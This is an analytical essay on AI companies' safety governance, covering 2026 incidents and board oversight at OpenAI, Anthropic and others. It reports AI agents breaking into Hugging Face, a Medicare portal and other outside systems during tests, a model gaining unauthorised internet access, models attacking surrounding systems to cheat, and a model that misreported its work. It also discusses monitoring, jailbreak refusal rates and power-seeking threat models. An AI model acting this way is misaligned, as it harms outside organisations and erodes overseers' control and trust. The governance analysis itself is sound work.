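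An incident gets leaders' attention even if they read nothing, because victims complain and reporters call. If leaders act only after incidents, their company's written risk analysis makes little difference. Learning from incidents is still worthwhile, as aviation became much safer by investigating crashes. But frontier safety frameworks deal with harms that could kill thousands of people, and it would be terrible to learn of those risks from the first incident.

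### Computing power for alignment research

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out how to align AI systems that are far more capable than humans, which means making them behave as people intend. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, over four years. The company did this because it accepted an argument from its own researchers, not because of an accident. They argued that existing methods depend on people checking a model's work, and would fail once people could no longer follow that work.

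Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's Superalignment team never came close to getting the 20% of computing power it had been promised, and that the company's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Fortune's sources were anonymous, but Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said publicly when he resigned that month that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI broke up the team at about the same time.

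Perhaps nobody at OpenAI ever decided to break the promise. A company decides on a release once but allocates computing power continually, and product teams with paying customers always want the same chips. Even an executive who believed in the research could have refused each request for a reason that seemed good at the time. Sutskever was also a director when OpenAI made the promise, so until he lost his seat after Altman's return that November, the board had a member who could see how much computing power the team was getting.

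By October 2026, OpenAI was using a "low double-digit percentage" of its computing power for alignment. Jason Kwon, now the company's chief strategy officer, gave this figure to an Australian parliamentary inquiry, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). This is probably much more computing power than the 20%, which was a share of what OpenAI had in 2023, not of what it has now. If capacity tripled every year after 2023 (an assumed rate), 20% of the 2023 amount would be 20 ÷ 27, or about 0.7%, of the 2026 total.

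The two figures may not cover the same work. Kwon's could include training commercial models to follow instructions, which was not the 2023 team's purpose. He also said, after a summer of incidents, that the share had "substantially increased". This suggests that the incidents did more to raise the alignment budget than the 2023 argument had, though he didn't give the earlier share.

### The Hugging Face breach

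In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other services. Sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* say OpenAI did not notice for a week.

After learning of the breach, OpenAI immediately stopped the runs in its research clusters in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet, then checked each type of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and held back its largest planned training run for longer, until 28 August. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the breach.

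OpenAI wrote on 18 August that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that expanded monitoring requires additional computing power equal to roughly 20% of what is used to run the monitored models.

An event clearly prompted the first of these pauses. It is harder to say whether OpenAI's own analysis should have prompted one sooner. In its technical report on the breach, OpenAI concedes with hindsight that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. Before July, the company concentrated its monitoring on the work it ranked as riskiest and left some runs with tools unmonitored. After the breach, it changed that ranking and extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved.

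### Astra's Critical rating

In early August, OpenAI spent several days testing how well Astra, a model that had played no part in the Hugging Face breach, could find and exploit security flaws. On the night of 6 August, it concluded that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework. Its first response came the next day, when it paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and announced this in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The framework required OpenAI to slow development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

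The company acted while it was still unsure whether Astra was at the Critical level, which it did not confirm until 1 September. Unlike the company in the earlier invented example, it treated the uncertainty as a reason for caution.

OpenAI also said in its September announcement that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. So the finding delayed Astra by several weeks and changed the terms of its release, but did not stop it. OpenAI limited the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers and trained the model to refuse more harmful requests. In OpenAI's tests, which used tricks to try to get forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It still failed to refuse about one request in 12, though separate filters are supposed to catch some of those.

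OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the behaviour behind the July breach. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI built the test around a failure it already knew about.

OpenAI warned that the safeguards might interrupt customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

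The effect of the Astra finding is difficult to separate from that of the breach, which had happened only weeks before. In its 18 August post, OpenAI gave both as reasons for slowing down, and its two-week pause covered some of Astra's training. The framework had included plans for a finding like this since 2023, so the test results alone should have forced some delay. But the breach probably made the new security rules stricter and must have made executives more willing to enforce them.

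The decision to release is easier to question than the decision to pause. OpenAI had announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported, and had admitted that it needed a broader approach. Two weeks after the announcement, it judged Astra safe enough under the existing version. It did add safeguards that the old rules didn't require, including monitors that can stop Astra during a customer's task, so the weakness of those rules may not have mattered much in this case. Still, OpenAI was both writing the new standard and deciding whether its own product was ready.

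### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access that it should not have had. The pause lasted 11 days and also covered OpenAI's internal use of its frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

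After containing the incident, OpenAI set teams of agents to look for other ways out of its research systems, rather than fixing only the one fault. They found previously unknown flaws. The incident started the pause, but this analysis determined what OpenAI had to repair before ending it. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after judging for itself that the repairs were adequate. It also said it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards that METR and Redwood Research had found in their review, but the two groups had not verified this, The Straits Times reports.

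During the same pause, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its instructions and authorisation, or for how it told users what it had done. Jain described a trade-off, because a model that stays within its limits may also give up too easily when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at persisting. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* notes that The Wall Street Journal first reported the decision.

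On its face, this decision was based on fairly specific analysis. GPT-6.1 Astra had caused no known harm, and the company gave up its release because of how the model behaved in tests. The company gave up less than it would have by withholding the original Astra, since customers already had that model. A model that exceeds its instructions and describes its work badly is also a poor product, so a company that cared only about sales might have held it back too.

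Outside pressure was unusually strong that week. OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had accessed public information on the websites of two US government agencies, and the heads of several AI companies were about to meet President Trump. A release that went wrong would have been very embarrassing. Readers can't tell from the public record whether executives would have made the same decision under less pressure.

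### Anthropic's halted tests

In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had missed them, thezvi points out, until similar incidents at OpenAI prompted a large review of old tests.

Anthropic then stopped outside organisations from running cybersecurity evaluations on its unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). By the end of August most of this training had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for staff to review them by hand and others for a better monitor, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security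 efforts*. Gizmodo found no date in Anthropic's post for the return of outside evaluations, but IT Pro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company was lifting the pause.

Anthropic's tests before release should have caught the problem, but Anthropic admits that the tests "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". An executive who had read and understood all the results would have had no reason to stop anything. Anthropic has since added tests for this kind of behaviour, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the rules.

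Anthropic made an earlier decision that had less to do with the July disclosures. Gizmodo reports that from early April the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, which took priority over research where necessary. Around the same time, it said it would not release its Mythos model to the public because of cybersecurity concerns. Anthropic seems to have been responding to what the model could do, even though the move left fewer engineers to work on products.

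A company can withhold a model for reasons other than caution. Anthropic also has no plans to release Model 2, a somewhat more capable system that it uses internally. thezvi suggests several possible reasons, including that the model is too specialised, too dangerous, or too useful to competitors.

### Contractor chats without biological-weapons filters

Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that its filters for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on outside contractors' chats with its models for 11 months, from May 2025 to April 2026. The contractors rated the models' answers and tested their safeguards. About 50,000 people had access to the models without these filters and produced some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

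Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything people had typed during that period. The search marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but Anthropic staff had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to provoke bad behaviour. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This result is reassuring, though they may have missed something because they read so few of the transcripts.

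The discovery also changed an earlier finding. In February, Anthropic had assessed the risk from its models as "very low". It now says the correct rating at the time was "low", because the first report did not cover the contractor platforms. If Anthropic followed its policy, its directors received that first report, but they could not have learned about the missing filters from it.

It is unclear how Anthropic discovered the gap. The same month the filters came on, an outsider told the company about a separate problem: a few contractors had used models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. This had gone on for several weeks, but Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of learning of it. As with the Hugging Face breach, most of the delay was in noticing the problem.

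Anthropic also attributed the report's most prominent change to recent incidents, in this case in cybersecurity evaluations. It raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", but added that its arguments probably still supported "very low". Senior people at Anthropic disagreed about the change, which is evidence that some of them engaged with the analysis rather than merely signing off on the rating. But the dispute became public only through a review of the report that Anthropic had Claude write, and it is unclear which senior people took part or whether any directors did.

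Claude's review also criticised the report itself, finding one section more reassuring than the evidence justified and objecting that Anthropic had removed an important incident from the public version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said two of them would have been worth addressing in more detail given more time, but it published anyway. No policy deadline was close, since Anthropic's policy allows up to six months between reports and the February report was less than six months old. However, delaying the report would have kept everything else in it from the public, so publishing the criticisms alongside it was a defensible compromise.

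Anthropic had meanwhile changed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" people who wanted to make them, and now covers models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to the report, Anthropic's current models may help significantly but do not meet the new threshold.

A company can respond to an inconvenient finding by changing its product or by changing the rule. "Significantly help" is vague enough to cover a good textbook, so there was a case for more precise language, but it isn't known whether Anthropic rewrote the rule for that reason or because the finding was inconvenient. thezvi accepts the new version as a description of the main danger but worries that it ignores others. He expects AI companies to adjust a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.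 He thinks they should keep to it even then, because people rushing to release a model find it easy to believe that a rule shouldn't apply. But he thinks OpenAI and Anthropic have so far made good decisions about which models to release.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's slowest known response was to an incident involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

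Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) cites documents released in the Australian parliament showing that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of old training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the team emailed the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. The agency's staff first noticed the message the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email.

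The email came 83 days after the break-in. OpenAI apparently did not know about the incident for most of the first 54 days, but ignorance does not excuse the delay over the last 29.

Kwon told the Australian inquiry in October that OpenAI wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anybody. Kwon also said, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, that people at the company had thought of it as "a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. If so, the finding may have stayed with security staff in August and not reached anyone senior enough to foresee a foreign government's reaction. Or executives may have known and chosen to wait. Neither explanation establishes when Altman or Kwon first heard.

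The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Altman declined to appear at the hearing and sent Kwon, who apologised. OpenAI said that in future it would notify victims before it had all the facts, and Kwon told the inquiry that it had reported another hack to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on computing to search its records for more incidents, and had by then informed over 100 organisations.

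Public attention may explain part of this improvement. In September, OpenAI confirmed that a group of its agents had hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year, but only after Reuters reported it. Employees told Reuters they had known for weeks, according to Nolan (2026). The hijacking closely resembled the start of the Hugging Face breach, and an earlier warning could have been valuable, but it isn't clear that anyone at OpenAI knew about the hijacking before July.

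### Meta's delay of Muse

ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2026 that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. If Meta's reviewers had rated the risk as "high", the company's 2025 framework would have required it to wait. But it is hard to treat this as a case of analysis changing a decision without knowing what the reviewers found, how long the delay lasted or whether the model was otherwise ready. Zuckerberg also had a reason to mention the delay, because it made Meta look capable of restraining itself when he was suggesting that the industry did not need a collective slowdown.

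### Who made these decisions?

OpenAI's posts about Astra and the August pauses use "we" throughout and do not name the people who made the decisions. The table lists who explained each decision in public, which is often the best available clue to who made it, and what is known about outside directors' involvement.

| Decision | What prompted it | Who explained it | Outside directors' involvement |
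|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pauses | The Hugging Face breach and early results for Astra | Unsigned company post | Not mentioned in the post |
| Restrictions on Astra and its release | Internal tests, soon after the breach | Company posts and a vice-president of research | Not mentioned in the posts |
| OpenAI's September pause | A model's unauthorised internet access | Company statement | Unclear |
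| Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests | Head of safety systems | Unclear |
| Telling Australia about Medicare | A review of old runs after the breach | Chief strategy officer | Unclear |
| Anthropic's pauses | Break-ins found after OpenAI's breach | Company posts | Unclear |
| Anthropic's corrected February rating | Discovery of the missing filters | Risk Report | Policy requires sending them the report after executives approve it |
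| Delay of Muse | Unspecified safety and security concerns | Chief executive | Unclear |

OpenAI has promised to brief its Safety and Security Committee before major releases, so at least some directors should have heard about Astra (the next section covers the committee's powers). The promise doesn't cover pauses in training, but directors probably heard about those anyway, because stopping a company's most important work for two weeks is hard to hide from its board. They may have heard only after management had stopped the work, which would have left them little to decide except when to restart it.

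Anthropic's outside overseers, the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, had a clearer opportunity to act. They can request an external review of a Risk Report, but had not done so when the August report came out. thezvi thinks they should request one next time. They have good reason to, because the August report shows that the February report gave them too low a rating, and Anthropic now thinks it more likely that it has missed similar problems.

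## What can a board safety committee do, and does having one help?

A board committee lets a few directors spend more time on risk than the whole board can. Its members can make a document as long as Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report their main reading, and they are probably more likely than other directors to finish it. Senators on the Intelligence Committee seem to have been more likely than other senators to finish the Iraq estimate.

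A committee can also make matters worse. Other directors may stop paying attention to safety because they assume the committee is handling it, and executives can point to the committee whenever anyone asks about the subject.

### What a committee needs

In the invented example earlier, the directors heard about the model five weeks after its launch. A committee with the power to stop launches would have changed nothing if it had heard that late. Such a committee also needs a rule that no launch can happen until it has seen the analysis, and at least one member who can notice that the model's success rate was still rising when testing stopped and ask why it stopped then.

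That member must also be willing to ask. Directors who own a lot of the company's shares, or owe their seats to its chief executive, have a reason to let the launch go ahead. Few people have both expertise and independence, because most people who understand the most capable models build them for a living, have done so in the past, or might want to. A committee can mix experts with outsiders, but the outsiders may defer to the experts.

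A board safety committee needs its own staff. Most directors have other jobs, so somebody else has to compare the two-page summary with the full report and call the evaluator about the appendix. If that person works for the chief executive, the committee is still relying on management. The committee could instead hire two or three analysts whom only it can dismiss, which would cost a large AI company very little. Evaluators and outside testers could also talk to these analysts between meetings.

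### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the month Jan Leike resigned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was a member, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. The committee spent 90 days reviewing the company's safety processes, and its recommendations included making the committee itself independent. The board agreed that September. Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members, according to OpenAI, were Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, Paul Nakasone, a retired general, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

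The committee's job includes approving OpenAI's safety framework and receiving reports on models after their release. In one of its first reviews, of the September 2024 model o1, it looked at both the test results and the criteria OpenAI had used to judge them. Checking the criteria matters because a model can pass any test if the pass mark is low enough.

The strength of the committee's main power is less clear. OpenAI wrote that the committee and the full board have the authority to delay a release, and O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, describes an authority to halt one. But Kolter told O'Brien that the committee can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", and management could refuse a request. Kolter was speaking in an interview and may not have meant to describe a weaker power, but the difference would matter a great deal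 in a dispute.

In October 2025 the committee became part of OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whom OpenAI had to satisfy before it could adopt a more conventional business structure. OpenAI promised to put safety and security decisions before financial considerations. The committee stayed with the non-profit foundation. Kolter is only an observer on the company's board, but the other three committee members sat on it, so most of the committee also had to think about revenue.

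Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. The agreements still made the committee more secure, because OpenAI's directors would now have to explain any move to weaken it to two state governments. Previously, they could have voted for the change and announced it in a blog post.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee has ever used its power. Kolter declined to say whether it had stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. OpenAI could publish a yearly count of the releases the committee reviewed, delayed or approved with conditions without helping attackers.

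OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the committee, which had the power to delay the release, evidently allowed it. Its members may have studied the evidence on Astra's Critical rating and found the safeguards good enough, or they may have accepted management's account of the evidence.

The power to block releases also doesn't cover much of what went wrong that summer. The Hugging Face breach happened during a test, so blocking every launch that year would not have prevented it. OpenAI's proposed safety cases for training would only partly address this, because the committee could read the safety case for a training run but not veto the run.

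### Paul Christiano joins the committee

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, joined the committee in September 2026. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and now advises the US government on technology. He is also a non-voting observer on the commercial company's board, according to Raj in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within one year and 15% within three. He argues that AI systems may soon be able to do all of AI research, perhaps in several months or several years. Each improvement would then produce better automated researchers, and six months of this might bring more progress in algorithms than the past decade. He also argues that developers train agents to maximize reward, which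 could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. He thinks the incidents of 2026 show that this is more than a theoretical possibility.

He cautioned that the percentages express a subjective belief and do not come from a precise model. They do imply that he expects the danger to grow. If the first year passes safely, the chance of a catastrophe in the next two is:

1 − 0.85 ÷ 0.96 ≈ 11.5%

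That is about 6% a year, up from 4%. In the illustrative safety case by Buhl and colleagues, the risk is unacceptable if a system has a one in ten million chance of killing 1,000 people in a year. Christiano's 4% for the first year is 400,000 times higher, although it covers the whole industry and a different kind of event.

Christiano does not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He said his joining neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour they can verify.

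So the committee has at least one member, Christiano, who can probably follow any technical analysis OpenAI produces and who was already worried when he joined. But he has only one vote, and because the committee's proceedings are confidential, outsiders will find it hard to learn whether the other members listen to him. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra later that month, but no public evidence connects him with the decision.

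It is unclear whether the committee has its own staff. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode, a sharp critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. OpenAI's 2024 description of the committee mentions regular contact with the company's safety and security teams, but no staff of the committee's own.

That contact depends on employees being willing to talk. Some directors had it. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the committee and two other bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that Balesni had been working with board members and senior executives on keeping models' reasoning readable to monitors. OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers in autumn 2026, and their letter gives only one side of that dispute. Whichever side is right, a committee with its own analysts would have lost less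 when they left.

### How Anthropic's Trust chooses directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose some of the company's directors, but it cannot ordinarily stop a release. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public interest against profit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this form does not make directors answer to the public for how they weigh the two. The company therefore created a special class of stock that pays nothing and lets the trustees elect part of the board.

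Anthropic's board has seven seats. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the Trust was entitled to fill four of them in October 2026. Reed Hastings (co-founder of Netflix), Chris Liddell (a former White House official) and Vas Narasimhan (chief executive of the drug company Novartis) held three of those seats, and the fourth was vacant. The other directors were Dario and Daniela Amodei, elected by holders of common stock, and Yasmin Razavi, elected by investors.

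The vacancy mattered because, until the Trust filled its fourth seat, its three directors could not outvote the other three. If the board split evenly, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would break the tie.

Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing changes the arrangement. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report, says the Trust will control a majority of board seats and the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes for the rest. But HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* adds a condition on the seventh seat.

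| Seats | October 2026 | Under the filing |
|---|---|---|
| Three | Trust elects | Trust elects |
| One | Trust elects (vacant) | Trust nominates, and the board's nominating committee must consent |
| Three | Shareholders elect | Shareholders elect, with the founders holding 50.1% of the votes |

HeadTopics reports that the founders will probably control the nominating committee, and KSL reports that Daniela Amodei will sit on it. If these reports are right, the trustees can count on three of the seven seats and need the founders' agreement on a fourth, which would give them a majority.

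The trustees also can't dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would have to elect directors willing to do it, and those directors would then face what OpenAI's board faced in 2023. The Trust is therefore slower than OpenAI's committee. The trustees can replace directors who ignored a warning, but usually only after the launch.

### Who the trustees are

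The Trust had four trustees in October 2026, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation, chairs the Trust. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July, and Stubbs joined in October.

Anthropic says the Trust's members should have expertise in AI safety, among other subjects, but none of these four is known mainly for work on it. Stubbs is probably best placed to judge the technical arguments. His best-known work overturned what most physicists believed about the expansion of the universe, so he should be comfortable questioning a confident conclusion, though he may not be when the subject is biological weapons. Bernanke has the most relevant experience outside science, because he ran a central bank during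 a crisis that many banks' risk managers had failed to foresee.

The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, left to become an Anthropic executive. His move gives critics their simplest argument about independence, which is that trustees who hope for a job at the company may not want to annoy the people who run it. There is no evidence that this influenced Cuéllar, but a rule against hiring trustees for two years after they leave would remove the doubt.

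The agreement that governs the Trust is not public, and loops presumes that a large enough majority of shareholders could use it to dissolve the Trust. HeadTopics reports that Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the Trust can hold Anthropic accountable on AI safety only up to a point. Kahn instead describes a complaint that the Trust and the founders' votes together leave public shareholders with little say.

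In its defence, Anthropic (2026) says that the trustees hold no equity and are independent of management and investors. They also elect their own successors, so the chief executive cannot appoint friends to the Trust. Anthropic's filing describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and their votes would help them resist investors who wanted to cut spending on safety.

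This is a good answer to the worry that investors will take over, but a weaker one to the worry about executives, which is more relevant to risk analysis. Dario Amodei is a founder, runs the company and approves the Risk Reports, so an arrangement that protects the founders from shareholders also protects him.

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Liddell. The Trust elected both, which is some evidence that they are independent. Narasimhan's industry also has long experience of holding products back when trials go badly. But he has another large company to run, and a committee of two cannot easily do its work with one member absent. It is unclear whether the committee can delay a release, or whether it sees a Risk Report before the executives approve it.

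### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 six companies promised to have a committee of this kind. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a single page, and it describes four layers of protection, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026):

1. Internal controls monitor models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and keep them from entering systems without permission.
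2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The fourth layer would give directors two sources of information besides the chief executive, which is more than OpenAI's directors had in 2023. If the auditor and the internal team disagreed, the directors would also have a good place to start asking questions.

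But the Accord has no legal force. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that President Trump called it "morally binding". The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. The Accord gives the committee no stated power to delay a release or pause training, so a company could comply by having three directors receive reports without acting on them.

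The companies agreed on some dates at a meeting with officials on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each should form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December, and will "aim" to have a board committee meet by 31 January 2027. If a company has no committee yet, management will probably choose the auditor, because that deadline comes first. An auditor who wants to keep the contract then has a reason to please the executives. The committee could fix this by taking over the decision on whether to renew the contract.

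Only two of the signatories have publicly identified a board committee with safety as its main subject, and OpenAI's is older than the Accord.

| Signatory | Relevant board committee | Does it meet the promise? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee, since 2024 | Probably, though it belongs to the foundation's board |
| Anthropic | Safety and risk committee | Probably; it is unclear when the board created it |
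| Meta | Risk and strategy committee | Unclear |
| Google | None publicly named for the Accord | Unclear |
| Nvidia | None publicly named for the Accord | Unclear |
| xAI (listed by the White House as SpaceX) | None publicly named for the Accord | Unclear |

Meta (2026) told shareholders in April, five months before the Accord, that its risk and strategy committee oversees "core strategic business risks and opportunities". Meta could give that committee the Accord's work. But a committee that oversees opportunities as well as risks might find it harder to recommend giving up an opportunity.

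The blanks in the table mean that, for at least three of the six companies, shareholders and the public cannot yet name the directors responsible. They are not evidence that anyone has broken a promise, because the January deadline had not arrived when the companies met in December.

### Chief risk officers and internal audit

A committee that meets a few times a year depends on people who work on risk every day. Banks and insurers usually divide those people into "three lines of defence". Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, proposes the same division for AI developers in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). The first line is the teams that build the models, who are responsible for the risks they create. The second line, usually led by a chief risk officer, advises and challenges the first. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are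 doing their jobs.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is roughly a second line of defense, since it reviews evidence that other teams produce. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is harder to place because the job combines duties that a bank would normally divide among several people. Banks divide them partly so that one person's blind spot doesn't affect every stage.

Schuett argues for the third line in *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023). Internal auditors would continually assess a developer's risk management and report directly to the board. Senior management would have no authority over them. He thinks they could find practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers.

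Auditors can check only a sample, which makes them better at finding habits than single mistakes. Suppose a company writes 12 launch summaries a year and its auditors compare three of them, chosen at random, with the full reports. If one summary leaves out an important doubt, they have a 3 in 12 chance of picking it, or 25%. If six of the 12 do, the chance of picking at least one is:

1 − (6/12 × 5/11 × 4/10) ≈ 91%

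So directors should be worried if auditors find even one bad summary in a sample of three.

Schuett acknowledges that internal audit costs money and slows people down, that its value depends on the ability and courage of the auditors, and that there is little empirical evidence for the benefits he describes. In a 2023 survey, he and colleagues asked 51 experts about 50 possible practices for AI developers, including a chief risk officer, an internal audit team and a board risk committee. On average, the experts agreed with all 50. That much agreement is a little suspicious, because survey respondents can endorse a practice without giving anything up, and it doesn't show which practices a company should adopt first.

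The Accord's internal team could become a third line or only a second one, depending on whether its members repair the controls themselves. If they do, they will end up judging their own repairs. A company could avoid this by having the engineers who run the controls fix them, while the team checks the repairs and reports to the committee.

### What hospital boards show

Hospital boards are the closest thing to a large sample of boards with safety committees. Many have a committee on the quality of care, and researchers can compare death rates across hospitals, which nobody can do for AI catastrophes.

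*Enhancing board oversight on quality of hospital care* (Jiang, Lockee and Fraser, 2012) combined a survey of US hospitals with records of patient outcomes. Hospitals whose boards had a quality committee were more likely to follow other recommended practices for overseeing care, and had lower death rates for six common conditions.

This is only a correlation, and it could plausibly exist even if the committees save no lives. A rich, well-run hospital can afford better nurses and also tends to set up the committees that consultants recommend. A chief executive who cares about quality may both hire good doctors and ask the board for a committee. To rule out these explanations, researchers would need to see what happened when otherwise similar hospitals gained or lost a committee for unrelated reasons.

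*Hospital Governance and the Quality of Care* (Jha and Epstein, 2010) surveyed the board chairs of about 1,000 non-profit US hospitals to find out what directors knew and cared about. More than 700 replied, and fewer than half of them put quality of care among the board's top two priorities. Among hospitals that performed badly on standard measures, 58% of chairs said their hospital was better than average, and none said it was worse.

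The link Jha and Epstein found between active boards and good hospitals is again only a correlation. They also found that the chairs held wrong beliefs that they could have corrected using public data, and this finding doesn't depend on causation.

Directors of AI companies would find it harder to notice such a mistake. Hospitals all report on the same treatments in the same way, while each AI company largely chooses its own tests and thresholds. A director who reads that a model refused 91.5% of harmful requests cannot easily tell whether that is good. A committee could ask for the same figure for competitors' models and insist that an outsider run the comparison.

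### What bank risk managers show

The best-known study of risk officers, Ellul and Yerramilli's *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), covers the 2008 financial crisis. It scored about 70 large US banking groups on how strong and independent their risk management was. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was among its best-paid executives, and if the directors on its risk committee were experienced and met often. The study included pay because banks pay people roughly according to their importance, whatever the organisation chart says.

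Banks with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their shares did better. From 1995 to 2010, banks with a high score in one year also tended to have smaller extreme losses the next, measured by how far their shares fell on their worst trading days.

The scores came before the losses, so the losses cannot have caused the scores. But a bank whose owners dislike risk will probably both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid bad mortgages, so the study can't separate the effect of the officer from the effect of the bank's caution. Ellul and Yerramilli controlled for many differences between banks, but caution is difficult to measure.

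It also seems to matter whom the risk officer reports to. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better returns during the crisis than those whose officer reported to the chief executive. Most ordinary measures of good governance had no clear relationship with performance, and some had a negative one. These findings are also correlations, but they suggest that an independent board is not enough by itself, perhaps because independent directors were as keen as everyone else on profits that turned out to be dangerous.

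An AI company could easily copy the reporting line by giving its head of safety a direct route to the board committee and requiring the committee's consent to dismiss that person. Copying the pay would be harder. The researchers who make models more capable are among the most valuable employees in the world, and a head of safety who earns a fraction of what they do may have trouble getting them to wait.

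Risk officers in banking have another advantage, because a bank can check its predictions against thousands of small loan losses a year. An AI company has no comparable record for catastrophes and has to learn from tests and near misses, which makes it easier for a confident executive to argue that the risk officer is exaggerating.

### Boeing's safety committee

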